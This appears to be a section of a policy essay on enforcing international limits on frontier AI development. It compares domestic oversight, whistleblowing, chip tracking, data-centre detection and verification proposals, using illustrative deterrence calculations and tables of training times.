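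The United States still has much stronger domestic oversight, though V-Dem no longer counts it as a liberal democracy. Its judges have ruled against the Trump administration many times, and its newspapers investigate AI companies. A treaty would normally need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. This makes ratification difficult, which is one reason American presidents often prefer agreements they can sign alone.

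## What the evidence implies for frontier AI agreements

No state has ratified a treaty that limits how capable an AI system its companies may build, so researchers have no record of conduct to study. Any forecast has to rest on comparison with other treaties, and depends a lot on which ones are chosen. An agreement on how a government uses AI on its own people resembles a human rights treaty, because the other parties lose little if that government violates it. A limit on building dangerous systems resembles arms control, because a violation puts the other parties in danger too.

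### Using AI on a state's own people

The evidence on human rights treaties should apply fairly directly to agreements on police use of facial recognition, or on software that decides who gets welfare payments. It gives little reason to expect such agreements to change state conduct in a stable autocracy. The effect may be larger where people can organise and judges will hear their cases, though studies disagree about how much larger.

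A Dutch case shows how a treaty can work under good conditions. The government had used a system called SyRI to search personal data for signs of welfare fraud. Citizen groups sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The groups had a published law to challenge and judges who could apply the treaty directly. Campaigners in many partial democracies would lack at least one of these advantages.

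Lupu's point about evidence applies here too. If an automated system cuts a woman's benefits, she gets a letter that she can show to a judge, but a protester whom the police identify with cameras may never learn how they found him. A treaty is therefore more likely to restrain automated decisions than secret surveillance, even where judges are independent.

### Why a limit on building is different

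A dangerous AI system built in one country can harm others. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes American officials who suspect that people in China could use advanced US models to attack American infrastructure, and Chinese leaders who have the same fear about the United States. Each government therefore has a reason to care whether the other keeps its promises under an AI agreement.

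But retaliating in kind would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, a state punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for a while. If China answered a secret American training run with one of its own, it would hurt the United States but also increase the danger for everyone, including people in China. The threat is still believable, because China might well want to catch up.

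Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sees another difference from arms control. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could get far ahead. In AI, a country that expects its lead to be lasting and decisive has little reason to accept monitoring. If both sides expect any lead to be short, however, they both benefit from warning of what the other is doing.

A government doesn't expect its own warheads to act against it, but it may fear losing control of an AI system that its companies build. Leaders who have this fear have a selfish reason to respect the limit even if nobody is checking, which could make compliance easier.

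Some rules matter greatly to other states but are very hard to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither country has explained how the reported agreement on military decisions will work. A foreign government can photograph a data centre from orbit, but it can't tell whether an officer thinks before approving a target that software has chosen.

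### Who would object at home

Mobilisation to enforce a treaty depends on people who have a lot to gain from compliance. When police abuse a prisoner, the family knows who was hurt and has reason to act. A secret training run that breaches an AI agreement has no victims yet, and if it ends in disaster, the losses will fall on everyone, including foreigners who have no vote in the country responsible. The company that profits from the breach is a single organisation with lawyers and lobbyists to defend its interests.

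Some employees of AI companies have already mobilised, urging governments in an open letter to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where they also worry that a political backlash against AI could produce broad bans on new data centres. Such a backlash would put pressure on companies, but residents who object to a data centre's noise or power use will object just as much to one that complies with the treaty.

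The public may even take the government's side. Many citizens would see a secret lead over a rival country as protection. In the Turkish survey experiment, supporters of the governing party liked a refugee policy better when they heard it broke international law. That result may not carry over to AI, but a government that claimed its rival was cheating would probably get some sympathy.

Few people would be able to sue. In the earlier illustration of Powell and Staton's model, a torture victim who could recover 0.4 needed a 25% chance of an effective court. If the burden of suing is the same, a citizen whose share of a diffuse risk is worth only 0.05 would need a chance above 200%, so he would not sue even if the court were certain to be effective. Countries also differ in who may bring a case. Indian courts often hear public interest cases from citizens who have not been injured themselves,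 while American federal courts normally require a personal injury.

Secrecy makes that requirement harder to meet. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law by Amnesty International and others because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had fled the country, leaked documents about American surveillance. One was a court order to collect phone records under a different law, and it helped the American Civil Liberties Union show that the government had taken its records too. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the mass collection was illegal. The judges were independent in both cases, but only the second group had evidence that the government had collected its data.

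### What journalists, insiders and regulators could find out

A journalist could learn more about a large training run than about a beating in a police cell, because the run needs a large building. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and finds addresses in documents such as building permits. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. To prove a breach, a reporter would need to know what the chips had calculated, and the company holds those records. She would also have less to start from in countries where the government publishes few permits.

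The best domestic evidence would probably come from an employee. If 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. If the government also limits knowledge of the run to 20 people, that chance falls to 2%.

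In 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks. The law may not help much once a government treats a project as a military secret. Israel had competitive elections and capable courts in 1986, when the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper details and photographs of its secret nuclear weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not exposing a breach of it, but his treatment would still give an engineer good reason to hesitate before revealing a secret AI programme.

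Regulators with the power and the skill can demand records that journalists can't. No US federal law requires companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

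In China, several agencies share the work, and Delo reports that some of them lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a company while it trains a model.

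The skill a regulator needs depends on the rule. If the treaty limits computing power, officials have to know where the chips are and how long they have been running. That is closer to taxing a few cigarette manufacturers than to inspecting every bar, and a partial democracy with a modest administration might manage it. If the treaty bans dangerous capabilities, officials have to test models for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test for them.

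### How much outside detection would be enough

An example with invented numbers shows how much outside monitoring would have to make up for. A breach gains a government 10 and costs it 30 if anyone detects it. Domestic exposure has probability d and outside detection has probability e. If the two are independent, the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − d)(1 − e)

If e is 0.2 for every state, an open state with a d of 0.5 has a 60% chance of being detected and an expected penalty of 18, which is more than the gain from a breach. For a closed state with a d of 0.05, the chance of detection falls to 24% and the expected penalty to 7.2, which is less than the gain. Deterring that state would require an e of about 0.30. A partial democracy with a d of 0.15 has an expected penalty of 9.6, so a small improvement in outside monitoring could deter it.

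These results are sensitive to the stakes, so the next table shows how much outside detection would be needed to deter each state if punishment were weaker or the prize larger.

| Gain and penalty | Open state (d = 0.5) | Partial democracy (d = 0.15) | Closed state (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10, penalty 30 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Gain 10, penalty 15 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gain 25, penalty 30 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
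| Gain 10, penalty 8 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

When violating an agreement would bring large gains, even an open state needs a lot of outside monitoring, and its advantage over a closed state shrinks. If leaders believe that a lead in AI would be decisive, a free press and independent courts may not be enough to keep them from breaking the agreement. Even perfect detection won't deter violations if the penalty is smaller than the gain.

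The formula also treats domestic exposure and outside detection as independent, so it overstates the expected penalty for closed states. Foreign monitors rely on building permits, press reports and employees willing to talk, all of which are scarcer where d is low. If e is only 0.1 in the closed state, its expected penalty falls from 7.2 to about 4.4.

### Counting chips and finding buildings

Most research on outside monitoring concerns chips, because developers can't train frontier AI without enormous computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that researchers had focused more on monitoring known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

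New chips should be fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count the chips produced. The US government already tracks a few shipments. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) describes location trackers in the packaging of servers that investigators suspected smugglers were diverting to China.

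Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Epoch had traced just 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it had searched only for the largest ones.

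Whether hidden chips are enough to break a treaty depends on the treaty's limit on calculations per training run. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table combines their descriptions of buildings with rough training times, based on each chip completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

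| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. If the limit on training is 10²⁷ operations, a cheat with 10,000 chips would have to keep a fairly conspicuous building secret for eight years. If it is 10²⁴, a thousand chips in a building that looks like a supermarket could break it in a month. A lower limit would prevent more of the dangerous training but be much harder to enforce. Governments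 would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. But factories, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to investigate. They would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a closed government can block.

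### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately if governments let them in, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Learning what the chips are doing without stealing a company's secrets takes more work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could each provide largely independent evidence:

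- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that show whether declared work accounts for all the activity
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could use the last three soonest, because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The technical methods could eventually leave less room for doubt, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around them until engineers have built and tested much better versions. MIRI also warns that existing chips may not be secure against a state with large resources.

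This order of readiness is a problem in closed states and many partial democracies, because the methods that are nearly ready rely on people who dare to talk, and those that could work without them are still experimental.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would add monitoring hardware to data centres and send its records to a separate facility that both sides had checked. They expect verification to be much harder for AI in weapons and mobile devices. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also reports that the methods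 vary in maturity and need more testing.

### The case for doing without trust

Supporters of verification argue that a treaty doesn't need honest governments or brave journalists if each side can check the other. Wagman (2026) says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each country as long as it is confident the other is also constrained.

The most detailed optimistic plan is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, which Scott Alexander summarises in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and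 Cox, in a podcast summary, estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.12 million chips to China. If China hid 1.5% of them, the hidden stock would be about 17,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the table, these could perform 10²⁴ calculations in under two days but would need almost five years to perform 10²⁷. Hidden chips could therefore break a strict limit almost at once and still fall far behind monitored projects with 65 times as many. The argument that they would fall behind is strongest while the monitored projects keep advancing. If a treaty stopped all of those projects, as Scher and colleagues propose, a secret project would not fall further behind.

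A cheat might also spread a training run over many small sites linked by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident that concealment in general would be detected. They can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

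### Doubts about access, speed and punishment

Daley doubts that better instruments would settle disputes over verification. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each side based its number on how much uncertainty and spying it would tolerate, not on seismology. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

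Daley expects the same conflict over AI, because one data centre may train commercial models, analyse intelligence and serve the armed forces. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors can see. The other side will then be less sure that the government is complying and will ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Improved AI makes this worse, since the software that finds a forbidden training run in power records can also infer military secrets from them. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that each side can check what the other has collected, and testing it jointly before negotiating positions become fixed, though he doesn't claim that this would remove the conflict.

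Late detection would do more harm under an AI agreement than under most treaties. Chinese foam companies could stop using CFC-11 after scientists exposed the emissions, and the damage was limited. A trained model takes seconds to copy, and nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy. Daley points out that a system that detects a training run only after it finishes provides information but no warning. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have three days to find a run on 10,000 hidden chips before it reached the limit. Monitoring would have to be continuous, at least at declared sites, and the parties would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a suspected violation.

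Enforcement also depends on a state being willing to accuse a violator. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in its first 25 years. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that states don't use such rights when the violator has a great power as its patron. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. No state would then have to make an accusation, although a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

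Punishing the United States or China would be harder still. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the possible penalties, but few countries could impose sanctions on either without hurting themselves badly. In the earlier example, the penalty might fall from 30 to 15 or even 8. The two governments have not yet agreed on penalties. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that their planned channel for warning each other about AI incidents was not yet working.

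Threats to punish violations are more believable against countries that import their chips. If inspectors caught a data centre in Malaysia or India breaking a limit, suppliers could stop deliveries, which would deprive the government of something it values without anyone having to win a case in its courts. Suppliers have already begun to cooperate. VOA reports that the United States and nine partners, including India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in November 2026 committing them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The declaration doesn't limit training, but the same countries could refuse chips to a state that broke a training limit set elsewhere. Outside enforcement might work better in a partial democracy that depends on imported chips than in the United States, despite its stronger courts and press, but it would fail if a supplier valued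 the customer more than the treaty.
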